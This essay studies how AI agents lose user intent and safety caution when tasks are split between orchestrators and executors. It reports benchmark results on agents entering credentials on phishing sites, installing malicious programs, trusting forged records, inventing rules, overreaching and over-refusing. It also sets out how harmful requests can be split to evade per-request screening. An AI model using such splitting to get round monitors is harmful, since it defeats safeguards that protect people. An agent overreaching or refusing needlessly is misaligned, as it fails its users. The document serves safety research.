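The manual gives an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan. Sherman sent one six days later and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. Grant could tell from this that Sherman understood how his part served the rest of the campaign.

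Short orders like these depend on shared knowledge. The US Army tells commanders not to repeat standard procedures or anything the force commonly understands. The US Marine Corps' *The Conduct of War* recommends long working relationships and face-to-face conversation, so that people can understand each other from a few key phrases. An executor that starts with no record of the user can rely only on its general training.

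Commanders who share a purpose still need to coordinate. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave commanders a target and 48 hours to reach it, and told them not to ask for reinforcements. At one point, a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. The US Army therefore wants tighter control over operations that depend on timing, such as landing troops by air.

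### How often officers acted as their commander intended

Lawrence Shattuck tested whether statements of intent worked in four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade's order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. The commander had a week to write orders for four company commanders, who then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back.

Shattuck next gave the company commanders two surprises. In one, something blocked their assigned task, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to guide them in both cases. Shattuck asked the battalion commanders what they expected each company to do, then showed them what the company commanders had chosen. With 16 company commanders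 and two surprises, there were 32 decisions:

| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Matched what the battalion commander intended | 11 |
| Matched only by coincidence, after the officer misread the situation | 3 |
| Differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted it | 3 |
| Did not match | 15 |

The battalion commanders counted 17 matches, or 53%. Leaving out the six doubtful ones reduces the figure to 34%.

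Officers who matched their commander's intent went back to the written statement and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who didn't match it generally didn't refer to the statement. Some kept to their assigned task even when events nearby threatened the larger aim. Others understood a technical term, such as "delay", differently from their commander. The officers had served under their commanders for one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. That is some evidence against the Marine Corps' emphasis on familiarity, but 16 officers are too few to settle the question.

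The study had no comparison group whose orders left out the purpose, so it can't show how much stating the purpose helped. It does show that people can act against a purpose even after receiving it in writing and having a week to study it.

In a training method based on the study, the commander and each subordinate separately reason aloud about the same surprise, then compare recordings. An orchestrator could do something similar with little effort by asking an executor, before it starts deleting files, what it would do if one of them turned out to be a signed contract.

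### Building a trustworthy whole from small tasks

Factored cognition is the proposal to solve hard problems by dividing the thinking into many small tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the rest. The research organisation Ought developed and tested the idea. If it worked, people could check each step of an AI system's reasoning even when the whole was too long or difficult for anyone to follow.

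Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment appeared earlier, proposed building a powerful assistant in this way. A person, H, splits a hard question among many copies of an assistant, A, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate what the whole group does, and repeat the process:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

"Amplify" means giving H many copies of the current assistant, and "distil" means training the next assistant to imitate the group. The argument that this keeps the assistant helpful has three steps:

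1. The first assistant is weak and is trying to help H.
2. If every copy is trying to help H, then H and the copies together form a group that is trying to help H.
3. If training preserves this, the next assistant is trying to help H too, and so is every assistant after it.

Christiano's claim about splitting, step 2, doesn't require each copy to know everything H wants. A copy that is trying to help will also want H to notice and correct its mistakes, so small misunderstandings shouldn't grow.

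AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that a whole may not share the properties of its parts. A thousand honest clerks, each doing one line of arithmetic for an employer they want to help, could together be running a program that plans a fraud. Their honesty would ensure that the program ran correctly but wouldn't change what it did.

One reply is that the clerks aren't helping in Christiano's sense, because they do their sums without asking what the sums are for. Christiano's argument concerns workers who choose how to split the problem with H's wishes in mind and can decline a step they don't trust. This reply defends step 2 only if the workers know enough to use that freedom. A clerk given one line of arithmetic has no basis for objecting, and neither does an executor given the command "Delete file 14".

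Giving each worker more context would help, but William Saunders described a drawback in 2018. A worker who reads long messages can understand more of the problem, but a long message can also contain something that misleads the worker. Limiting each worker to a few words reduces that risk but also limits how much of the problem the worker can understand.

Ought's experiments tested whether small steps could add up to good judgments. In one, reported in 2020, people evaluated short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The group could identify some bad arguments because a step looked implausible. But people often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

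Ought later used language models as the workers. In 2023 it reported gains over methods that split the work less on three tasks involving scientific papers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% on judging whether patients had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing research. People achieved this by finding the steps that failed and splitting them further or giving them more context. Splitting can therefore improve accuracy when somebody can see the whole process and repair it. But the researchers could check the answers to these tasks, and neither experiment measured whether workers served a purpose they hadn't been told about.

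### Treating an instruction as evidence

Even a perfect copy of the user's words may be incomplete. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's records show that most of the payments that timed out had gone through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so they couldn't have mentioned it.

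They propose that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs and look for further evidence in the project itself. To see how often this matters, they examined 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the job turned out to require. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that those users added later. The people who judged this counted evidence that appeared during the work, such as error messages, so an agent couldn't have had all the evidence at the start. An orchestrator that writes every command in advance would miss such evidence, and the executor that receives the error message may not have the context that shows why it matters.

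The researchers then built a test called TiGanEval, which they published in October 2026. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from files, records or experiments. The partial instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The researchers compared three conditions:

- Literal: the agent gets the partial instruction and treats it as complete.
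- Evidence: the agent gets the same partial instruction, but its prompt tells it to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate.
- Full: the agent gets the evidence prompt and an instruction that states all five requirements.

An agent succeeds only if it meets all five requirements. If it fails in the literal or evidence condition, a simulated user describes a problem with the result, such as a double charge. The agent can then try again, up to a total of four attempts. The table shows success rates for five of the eight frontier models.

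| Model | Literal, first attempt | Evidence, first attempt | Evidence, fourth attempt | Full, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 11% | 30% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 3% | 22% | 59% | 75% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 11% | 28% | 63% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19% | 25% | 61% | 81% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9% | 11% | 31% | 78% |

On the first attempt, the eight models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one, even with the evidence prompt. The drop is this large partly because the partial instructions left out at least three of the five requirements, and real instructions may leave out less.

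The evidence prompt raised the average share of requirements met by 16 to 34 points over the literal condition, closing between about a quarter and three-fifths of the gap to the full condition, depending on the model. Models did better on software tasks, where a missed requirement tended to make something visibly fail, than on research tasks, where they had to notice it in the records.

TiGanEval also tested a setup that resembles decomposition, in which three models wrote a plan and then carried it out in a separate phase. With this setup, the share of requirements met fell from 69% to 55% for Kimi K3 and from 66% to 55% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but rose from 42% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Liu and colleagues found that models often stopped investigating too early, then wrote and carried out a plan that covered only part of the job.

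Their review of 100 failures suggests that finding evidence is only part of the difficulty. In 21 cases, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never acted on the result. In another 11, it fixed the incident the user had reported but not the underlying rule. For example, an agent told about one double charge might refund that customer without fixing the checkout.

### Asking, attaching and checking

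TiGanEval relies on an agent that can explore a whole project, but many executors can't. There are three other ways to keep their work connected to what the user wants.

The first approach is to ask the user. In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to question the user before any other agent started work. If someone wrote "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the model would ask which city and what "best" meant, one question at a time, with suggested answers. It then wrote a complete version of the request for the other agents. The model correctly judged whether a request was vague in over 85% of tasks and recovered over 70% of the most important missing details.

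Asking the user can recover facts that no investigation would reveal, such as whether the manager still needs the contract. But users can only report what they know. The shop owner would have answered every question about the retry module honestly and still not mentioned the double charges. Someone also has to think of the question, and an orchestrator that hasn't opened file 14 has no reason to ask about contracts.

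Questions also take up the user's attention. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask users to approve actions as they arise. One request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of these prompts, and people who see too many start approving them without reading. "May I delete file 14?" is a poor question because the manager may not know what file 14 is. "File 14 is a signed contract. Is there another copy?" takes longer to write but gives the manager information on which to base a decision.

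The second method is to send the original request with each command. It is cheap when the request is one sentence long. The executor that deletes file 14 would then have the clues in the manager's wording, such as "old", and could check the orchestrator's interpretation against them. An orchestrator could combine the request with the elements of a military order:

- Task: delete file 14 by nine on Monday.
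- Purpose: to tidy the shared drive before visitors arrive (the orchestrator's guess).
- End state: the folder is empty, and the firm still has every document it needs.
- Limit: report anything signed instead of deleting it.
- The manager's words: "Clear out the old project folder before the auditors come on Monday."

Labelling the purpose as a guess lets the executor give it less weight than the manager's own words. If the original request is a long conversation, forwarding it gives the executor more to read and may expose private details it doesn't need. More text doesn't guarantee better work. In *AOrchestra*, executors did at least as well with a selection of the orchestrator's context as with all of it. A recap at the end of a conversation recovered only part of the performance GPT-4o had lost. The original request also can't supply a limit the manager never stated.

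The third method is to check each action against the request before it happens. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a checker called ProvenanceGuard that looks for the origin of each part of an action. It applies three tests to any action that would change something:

1. The tool must suit the job. If the user said "request $30 from Daniel", a tool that sends money to Daniel fails.
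2. The details must come from the request or from earlier results. If the user said $30, an action for $300 fails.
3. No different action may fit the request equally well. If one does, the agent is guessing and should ask.

In simplified notation, where x is the proposed action and y is any other:

Allowed(x) ⇔ Tool(x) ∧ Details(x) ∧ ¬∃y (y ≠ x ∧ Tool(y) ∧ Details(y))

The last part requires that no other action passes the first two tests. She and her colleagues compared this with asking a model whether an action matched the request. The error and interruption rates in the table are averages across 11 models, and the costs are averages across four commercial ones.

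| | Simple question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions missed, mostly vague requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong actions missed, office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Needless interruptions, mostly vague requests | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Interruptions of successful office work | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Cost per case | $0.003 | $0.011 |

The rise in needless interruptions comes from only 34 cases and could be due to chance. The checker averaged 3.6 model calls per case, which took 2.9 seconds with one fast model and 7.5 seconds with a model running on a single graphics card.

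ProvenanceGuard relies on the agent's own plan to decide what each action is for, which is a weakness when requests are split. If the plan is to delete everything in the folder, deleting file 14 fits the plan even if the plan doesn't fit the manager's request. The third test might still catch the problem, since "clear out" could also mean archive, but only if the checker receives the original request. If it received only the command "Delete file 14", it would find just one action that fit and would approve the deletion.

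Checking an agent's actions afterward can help explain what went wrong, but it can't restore a lost file. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's logged actions with the user's request by action, target and constraint, mainly to trace attacks that plant instructions in a web page or email.

The three methods fail in different places, so using one doesn't make the others unnecessary:

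| Method | Can recover | Will miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user | facts and wishes that only the user knows | needs the user is unaware of, and questions nobody thinks to ask | the user's attention |
| Sending the original request | reasons and limits the user put into words | anything the user left unsaid and the executor can't infer | extra text and exposure of private details |
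| Checking each action | actions with no basis in the request | a mistaken plan, and actions nobody proposed, such as making a copy | extra model calls, delays and interruptions |

Product makers have so far preferred to involve the user. None of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined automatically checked actions against the user's request. They take this as evidence that people are more reliable than automated checks, and point out that a request such as "fix this bug" is too vague to check much against. The point about vagueness is reasonable, but the lack of adoption is weak evidence that people are more reliable, since the survey dates from April 2026 and the methods are new. ProvenanceGuard sends the decision back to the user when a request is vague, so it combines automated checks with user involvement.

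### Acting on the wrong purpose

An agent that knows the purpose of its task can do harm that a more literal agent wouldn't. Researchers describe a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets. The user might have wanted to pay, refuse or just see what was owed. An agent that followed only explicit instructions would not have made the payment.

In 25 of TiGanEval's 100 failures, the agent went beyond the instruction but followed a rule it had invented instead of the one the project documented, and it defended that rule through later attempts. The test may also make initiative look safer than it is, because it scores only five requirements, and an unwanted extra change doesn't lower the score unless it breaks one of them.

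Overreach is more likely when the stated purpose is broad. An executor told only that the manager wants a tidy drive might delete a duplicate that wasn't on its list. One told that the manager wants the audit to go well might "correct" the dates on some invoices. Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions leads to ever wider aims, and each aim seems to justify more actions. An orchestrator should therefore pass on the purpose the executor needs for its own job and leave out broader aims that would mostly lead it to do other people's jobs.

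Armies deal with this by using the commander's intent to limit subordinates as well as guide them. According to the US Army, subordinates may use initiative only within that intent, and commanders keep some decisions for themselves. An officer can fully understand the purpose of a campaign and still have no authority to open negotiations with the enemy. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its rule against messaging a user's colleague unasked.

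An agent also has to decide when its guess is good enough to act on. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, L the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, so the agent should ask when:

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose an executor is 95% sure that nobody needs file 14, and losing a contract would cost the firm $10,000. Deleting the file has an expected loss of 0.05 × $10,000 = $500, far more than a minute of the manager's time is worth. If the executor archives the file instead, a mistake might cost $5 to undo, and the expected loss falls to 25 cents. The executor can then go ahead without asking, provided the manager would allow archiving.

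The formula depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimate of p, and agents that defend their own invented rules probably overestimate it. A more cautious policy would let an executor use a guessed purpose as a reason to stop, ask or choose a reversible step, but require clear permission for anything outside its command. That policy would have kept the agent from paying the tickets, and would still let an executor set the contract aside. It wouldn't suit every job, because an executor that stops to ask when the manager can't be reached may miss a legal deadline for erasing data.

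## When the executor no longer sees the danger

An executor can't stop for a danger it doesn't notice. Suppose the tidy manager writes, "IT sent an email about the old project folder. Please do what it asks." The email is from a thief, and it asks the reader to install an attached program. An agent that reads the manager's sentence and then the email might wonder why IT would want this. Neither the manager nor the orchestrator has tried to hide anything, but an executor that receives "Download the attachment" and then "Click Install" has less reason to wonder, even if the email is on its screen.

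### Harmless requests in dangerous situations

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, April 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a test of such situations with 300 computer tasks, all with harmless instructions. In 159 tasks the danger is already there, for example in a website that steals passwords. In the other 141 the agent does the damage itself by carrying out what looks like an ordinary job, such as sending a confidential document to an outsider. The test counts it as harm if the agent enters the user's details on a fake website, but not if it only opens the site.

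The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and in CoAct-1, a system in which an orchestrator writes subtasks and an executor carries them out with mouse and keyboard. They ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm. The table combines their results for the 12 task categories.

| Setup | Tasks with harm | Tasks refused in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 73.0% | 24.7% |
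| GPT-5 orchestrator, Sonnet 4.5 executor | 92.7% | 1.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 orchestrator, Sonnet 4.5 executor | 90.7% | 0.7% |

The rise from 73.0% to 92.7% may not come only from adding an orchestrator, because the orchestrator is also a different model. GPT-5 may be less cautious than Sonnet, and the researchers didn't test it alone. The bottom row removes the difference in models by using Sonnet in both roles, and most of the rise remains.

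The comparison has other flaws, but they probably explain little of the difference. Sonnet alone could take only 15 steps, while the team's executor could take up to 25, so Sonnet might have run out of steps before doing any harm. But of the 81 tasks in which Sonnet alone did no harm, it refused 74 every time. The instructions to the model that judged the results also leaned towards "unsafe" when an orchestrator planned something harmful and the executor failed to do it. Even so, that model agreed with human experts on 96.4% of the 250 CoAct-1 results they checked.

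Misleading pop-ups were an exception to the rise in harm. They caused harm in 94% of tasks when Sonnet worked alone, 90% with the GPT-5 orchestrator and 88% with Sonnet in both roles. The rate for Sonnet alone was already so high that it had little room to rise. The pop-ups also appeared only partway through a task, so the user's instruction contained no clue about them that an orchestrator could omit.

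### One model, three versions of the instruction

Ding and colleagues suspected that the subtasks hid something that would have put Sonnet on its guard. To test this, they chose 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused at the first step in every run when it worked alone, but that CoAct-1, with GPT-5 as orchestrator, had never refused. They then gave the tasks to Sonnet alone again, with three different instructions:

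| Instruction | Tasks with harm |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% (12 of 43) |
| All the orchestrator's subtasks, joined into one list | 79.1% (34 of 43) |
| A short instruction that Sonnet had reconstructed from the list and the first screenshot | 86.1% (37 of 43) |

Only the wording differed between the conditions that produced 27.9% and 79.1%. In both, one model worked alone from the same starting screen and could read the whole task. Splitting the request therefore made Sonnet less careful even when one agent received all the pieces. But the list differed from the original request in several ways: it was more detailed, gave step-by-step directions, and may have left things out.

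The reconstructed instruction helps to separate these explanations because it was short and general, like the original. If the step-by-step format had caused the increase in harm, the rate should have fallen back towards 27.9%, but it stayed high. (The further rise from 79.1% to 86.1% is only three tasks and could be due to chance.) The list apparently lacked something in the content of the original instruction, and Sonnet couldn't restore it even when given every subtask.

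This doesn't show that Sonnet misunderstood what the user wanted, because the researchers measured how often the reconstructed instructions led to harm, not how closely they matched the originals. Their prompt asked Sonnet to infer the user's intent and then write a "workable" instruction, which invites a description of the job with no doubts about it. Sonnet could have identified the purpose correctly and still left out the detail that had made it suspicious.

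The effect also looks larger than usual because the researchers picked 43 tasks in which Sonnet's caution had disappeared and left out those in which it had survived or had never existed. Chance played a part too, since Sonnet had refused all 43 tasks in every earlier run, yet 12 led to harm when the researchers tried the original instructions again. The new baseline is fair, but the subtasks still came from runs in which the team had failed to refuse, and fresh runs might have produced more cautious subtasks. Across all 300 tasks, adding an orchestrator raised the rate of harm by about 20 percentage points, not 50.

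### Smaller steps, fewer refusals

Ding and colleagues also tested whether subtask size mattered. They took 80 tasks in which CoAct-1 had caused harm at least once, again with GPT-5 as orchestrator and Sonnet as executor. The executor could take 20 steps in total, and they varied how many it could take per subtask.

| Most steps per subtask | Orchestrator's turns | Tasks the orchestrator refused | Tasks the executor refused |
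|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 (the whole task) | 1 | 15 | 2 |

The orchestrator had the user's instruction in every row, so not knowing what the user wanted can't explain why it refused less often. Ding and colleagues think that passing on the whole task made it write out a full plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, in which the risk was easy to see. A single command such as "Type the username" looks harmless. If they are right, splitting a request can make the agent that splits it less cautious, as well as the agents that receive the pieces.

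When the orchestrator passed on the whole task, it sometimes changed the task to make it safe. For example, one user asked the agent to follow the steps in an email about a frozen account, and the orchestrator instead told the executor to report the email as phishing. The researchers saw no such changes with the smallest subtasks.

But the refusals barely changed until the orchestrator stopped splitting the task, so this is weak evidence that each reduction in step size makes things worse. Even then, the orchestrator blocked only 15 of the 80 tasks. Sonnet, the executor, refused only two of the other 65 when it received the whole job in one message, although it often refused such tasks when a user asked. One possible reason is that the orchestrator had already blocked the most suspicious tasks. It had also reworded the user's request, which may have weakened Sonnet's caution as much as the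 splitting did.

Other systems show no consistent effect of step size. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, now a very old model, on openly harmful requests. On browser tasks, a single agent completed 10% of the requests, while a team whose orchestrator passed on one action at a time completed 3%. On programming tasks, the single agent completed 9% and the team completed 25%.

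### Lost intent and lost warning signs

Ding and colleagues conclude that splitting "obscures the user intent that would alert the agent to a malicious environment", but their users meant no harm. A user who asks an agent to install an update from an email wants the update and assumes that nobody will steal their passwords. Any executor told to install the program can guess both, but it may lack a sign that the program could steal passwords.

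An executor can therefore lose two different things, and they call for different remedies:

| | Lost intent | Lost warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| The executor doesn't know | that the manager wants to keep signed contracts | that the email probably isn't from IT |
| It would help to add | "Keep anything signed." | "This request came from an address the firm doesn't know." |
| It wouldn't help to add | "The email may be fake." | "The manager wants to do what IT asks." |

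Adding the purpose might make the executor in the last column less careful, because it gives an innocent reason for a dangerous step. This case also differs from the ordinary hand-off losses that Sun and colleagues studied. In those, an agent had already identified a restriction and the next message weakened it, whereas here possibly no agent has identified the danger.

Still, knowing the purpose can help an executor notice a danger. In one OS-BLIND task, the user wanted a new look for a command window, and an email supplied a program to install it. Claude Opus 4.5, working alone, read the program first, found that it collected passwords and refused to run it. Knowing the purpose helped to show that something was wrong, because a program that changes colours doesn't need passwords. Ding and colleagues' conclusion may be right about cases like this. Finding out how many there are would require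 one test that adds the purpose to the subtasks and another that adds a warning.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a test of single agents, comes closer to separating the two. It contains 600 office tasks in which no page is alarming on its own. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client named Mei. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40°C, and another records that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. The researchers changed only where a one-sentence warning appeared. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the harmful booking.

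| Where the warning appeared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the facts were on separate pages) | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| In the colleague's email | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| In the user's instruction, quoting the colleague | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| In the user's instruction, in the user's own words | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The user wanted the same thing in every row, so these differences come from the warning and its position. The same sentence worked much better in the instruction than on the screen. The orchestrator writes the executor's instruction, so an orchestrator that notices something odd should probably mention it there instead of relying on the executor to see it. Zhou and colleagues didn't test teams, so this is an inference from their results.

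A general safety reminder works much less well than a specific warning from the user. Telling the same model to check the screen for anything unsafe reduced harmful bookings from 77.6% to 55.5% without reasoning and from 50.0% to 28.3% with it. With a warning in the user's own words, the rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, respectively.

An executor can also see the danger and go ahead anyway. When a later version of the DeepSeek model made harmful bookings, it had noted the conflict in its reasoning before confirming in 81% to 87% of cases. An executor in that position needs both the facts and a clear instruction to stop.

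### Whether newer executors keep their caution

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also caused harm in about 88% of the 300 tasks in a second system, Agent-S2, so the high rate isn't peculiar to CoAct-1. But Ding and colleagues ran the tests on 43 and 80 tasks only in CoAct-1, so the explanation for the high rate is based on that system alone. Both models are also more than a year old.

The newest single agents can be much more careful. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 made no harmful bookings when the facts were on separate pages, and GPT-6.1 Sol, set to use little reasoning, made them in 3.6% of runs. But Opus 5.5's caution also led it to stop on 20.9% of the harmless versions of the tasks. Agents in these tests could also become cautious late in a job. About half of the DeepSeek runs that stopped in the spa-style tasks did so at the booking form, whereas Claude models that refused in OS-BLIND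 almost always did so at the first step. The two sets of tasks differ, though, and Zhou and colleagues' tasks give an agent no reason to refuse at the start.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested teams of newer models using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents answered questions from a store of files where the researchers had planted forged records. The forgeries had signs a careful reader could spot, such as a date earlier than that of the record they supposedly corrected. The table shows how often the forgery led to a wrong answer in 180 questions.

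| System | Strong model alone | With a weaker executor | With an equally strong executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forged record | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forged records | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one forged record | 0 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did no damage here when the executor was as strong as the orchestrator, though some other forgeries fooled the strong models even when they worked alone. With several forged records, Claude Opus 5 pointed out a sign of forgery every time it read the files itself, but the weaker executor mentioned it in only 96 of 180 reports. The orchestrator then gave the wrong answer in 22% of the cases where the report mentioned the sign and 64% of those where it didn't. With one forged record, leaving out the sign made no clear difference, so the missing warning explains at most part of the damage from delegation.

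These results seem to conflict with OS-BLIND, where Sonnet lost its caution even when the orchestrator was also Sonnet. Wang and Mannby tested newer models, but their executors also had a different job. They had to read records and report what they found, so judging the evidence was part of their work. An executor told to click a button has no such reason to examine the context.

Some executors stay cautious when they have to act. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 openly harmful tasks, using the same model as orchestrator and executor. When the executors had tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 delegated 33 of the tasks as an orchestrator and refused 32 of those as an executor. It never used a tool for a harmful purpose. But the orchestrator had removed or rewritten the harmful part of all 33 tasks before delegating them, so some of the work the executor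 refused may have been harmless. DeepSeek V3.2, by contrast, fully carried out more of the tasks as a team without tools (77.6%) than alone (30.6%).

Harm can rise even when executors refuse more requests. In Hagag and colleagues' programming tests, the share of requests that GPT-4o refused after planning rose from 2.5% for a single agent to 38.8% for a team with three specialised executors. Completed harm also rose, from 9.4% to 23.8%, because the orchestrator refused far fewer requests at the start than the single agent did, and the executors' refusals didn't make up the difference.

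Training may make executors more careful. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of refusing harmful requests and finishing ordinary jobs while avoiding a danger on the screen. It avoided harm on 64.3% of OS-BLIND's tasks. But the model worked alone from the user's own instruction, and Sonnet 4.5 appeared more cautious in that setup than when an orchestrator wrote its commands.

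## Requests split so as to hide their purpose

The users in OS-BLIND meant no harm, but some users do. The dishonest manager wants the invoices gone before the auditors arrive, and doesn't want whoever clears the folder to understand why. People hid what they wanted long before AI agents existed, often by hinting at it.

### The veiled bribe

A police officer stops a driver for running a red light. The driver would pay $50 to avoid a ticket but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt, and an honest officer would arrest anyone who openly offered a bribe. So the driver says that maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here. A corrupt officer will recognize the bribe, but an honest one couldn't prove that it was one. The remark gives the driver deniability, which means the driver can credibly claim to have meant something innocent.

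Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, worked out when such a hint pays. Let q be the share of officers who are honest, c₀ the cost of the bribe, c₁ the cost of the ticket and c₂ the cost of an arrest. The driver's expected costs are:

- Saying nothing: c₁
- Hinting: q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₀
- Offering openly: q × c₂ + (1 − q) × c₀

The last column of the table uses invented figures, with a $50 bribe, a $200 ticket, a $5,000 arrest and 90% of officers honest.

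| The driver | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| says nothing | ticket | ticket | $200 |
| hints | goes free for the price of the bribe | ticket | $185 |
| offers openly | goes free for the price of the bribe | arrest | $4,505 |

On these figures, an open offer would beat silence only if fewer than about 3% of officers were honest. A hint beats silence whenever any officer is corrupt, because hinting to an honest officer is no worse than staying silent.

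A veiled bribe works only if corrupt officers will accept vaguer remarks than honest officers will make arrests for. Pinker and colleagues show that if more direct remarks made both kinds of officer more likely to act, at the same steady rate, the driver's best choice would always be silence or an open offer. They expect the two kinds to differ because some innocent drivers also talk about settling things on the spot, so an honest officer who arrested everyone who did so might face a charge of false arrest.

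Hints of this kind do more than make a request polite. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) asked 114 people how characters in short stories would word a request. When a new employee needed help with statistics, people preferred polite but direct wording, even if the favour was large and the person asked was a near stranger or the boss. They preferred hints when the speaker couldn't be sure the hearer would go along with something improper, such as a bribe. A hint isn't guaranteed to protect the speaker, though. *Communication and deniability* points out that a speaker can always deny an implied meaning in theory, but some denials are much more credible than others.

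### Meant to be understood, or meant not to be

The driver's hint fails if nobody understands it, so the driver wants a corrupt officer to recognise the request, however vague the words. Speakers in Grice's account of communication likewise want hearers to recognise their intentions. Pinker and colleagues add that a hearer can interpret a hint only in context, so the driver also relies on the officer to connect the remark with the red light and the unwritten ticket.

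Splitting a harmful request among several executors works best if none of them recognises its purpose or has the context that would reveal it. The request can then succeed even with honest executors that would all have refused if they had understood it. A veiled bribe, by contrast, needs an officer who understands the offer and is corrupt enough to accept it.

An executor therefore can't assume, as the clerk at the railway station could, that the user chose the words to help it. It has to rely on keyhole recognition, which is harder here because the user knows they are being watched.

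Both kinds of concealment still work because innocent people say similar things. Innocent drivers talk much as the driver does, and innocent users also ask for the individual parts of a scattered request.

### The argument for concealment

Suppose that a harmful task needs three pieces of help, A, B and C. The concealment claim, that decomposition makes a harmful purpose easier to hide, then rests on four premises:

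1. Innocent people ask for A, for B and for C.
2. The service decides on each request by looking at that request alone.
3. No single part is enough to do the harm.
4. Somebody can combine the three answers elsewhere.

If all four are true, the service must either refuse A, B and C to everyone, including innocent people, or allow them and let the harmful task through. Judging each request more carefully won't help, because the request for A may be the same whoever sends it.

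Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, express the third premise formally. If h is the harmful goal and q₁ to q_k are the requests, then:

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

Here ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". The requests accomplish the goal together, and none of them does so alone.

The second premise describes single-request screening. The alternative is joint screening, in which a service considers related requests together when deciding whether to allow one. This can make a harmful purpose much easier to detect. Suppose 10 people with a harmful purpose ask for all three parts, A, B and C, and 10,000 innocent people ask for A. A service that looks only at requests for A should put the chance of a harmful purpose at about 0.1%. If one in a hundred of the innocent people also asks for B, and one in a hundred of those asks for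 C, only one innocent person asks for all three. A service that groups requests by person will find 11 people who asked for all three, 10 of them with a harmful purpose.

The result is less impressive if honest work often requires the same parts together. If one in ten innocent people who asked for one part went on to ask for the next, 100 of them would ask for all three, and only 9% of the people the service found would have a harmful purpose.

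Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a state-sponsored espionage group had misused Claude, partly by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

### Objections to the four premises

Innocent people may ask for something like one part of a harmful task, but not for exactly what the task needs. The more specialised the part, the fewer innocent people want it. Many managers clear out folders, but few also want every backup of last year's invoices deleted. If few enough honest users want a part, the service can question or refuse requests for it without turning many people away. This objection is strong for specialised technical help but weak for general knowledge and routine office work, where almost any part has thousands of ordinary uses.

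The second premise holds only for services built that way, and it also depends on who splits the request. If the dishonest manager gives an orchestrator the full request, the orchestrator has all of it, even if each executor receives a single command. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the orchestrator's record in such systems, because it contains every command the orchestrator sent. The premise is more likely to hold when the user splits the task before any agent receives it.

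The third premise often fails in practice, because most of the danger is in one part. Pramod and colleagues found that in many of their harmful test conversations, the agent had already done something plainly harmful several requests before the one that completed the goal. In such cases, a service can stop that part because it is harmful in itself, without having to infer the whole purpose.

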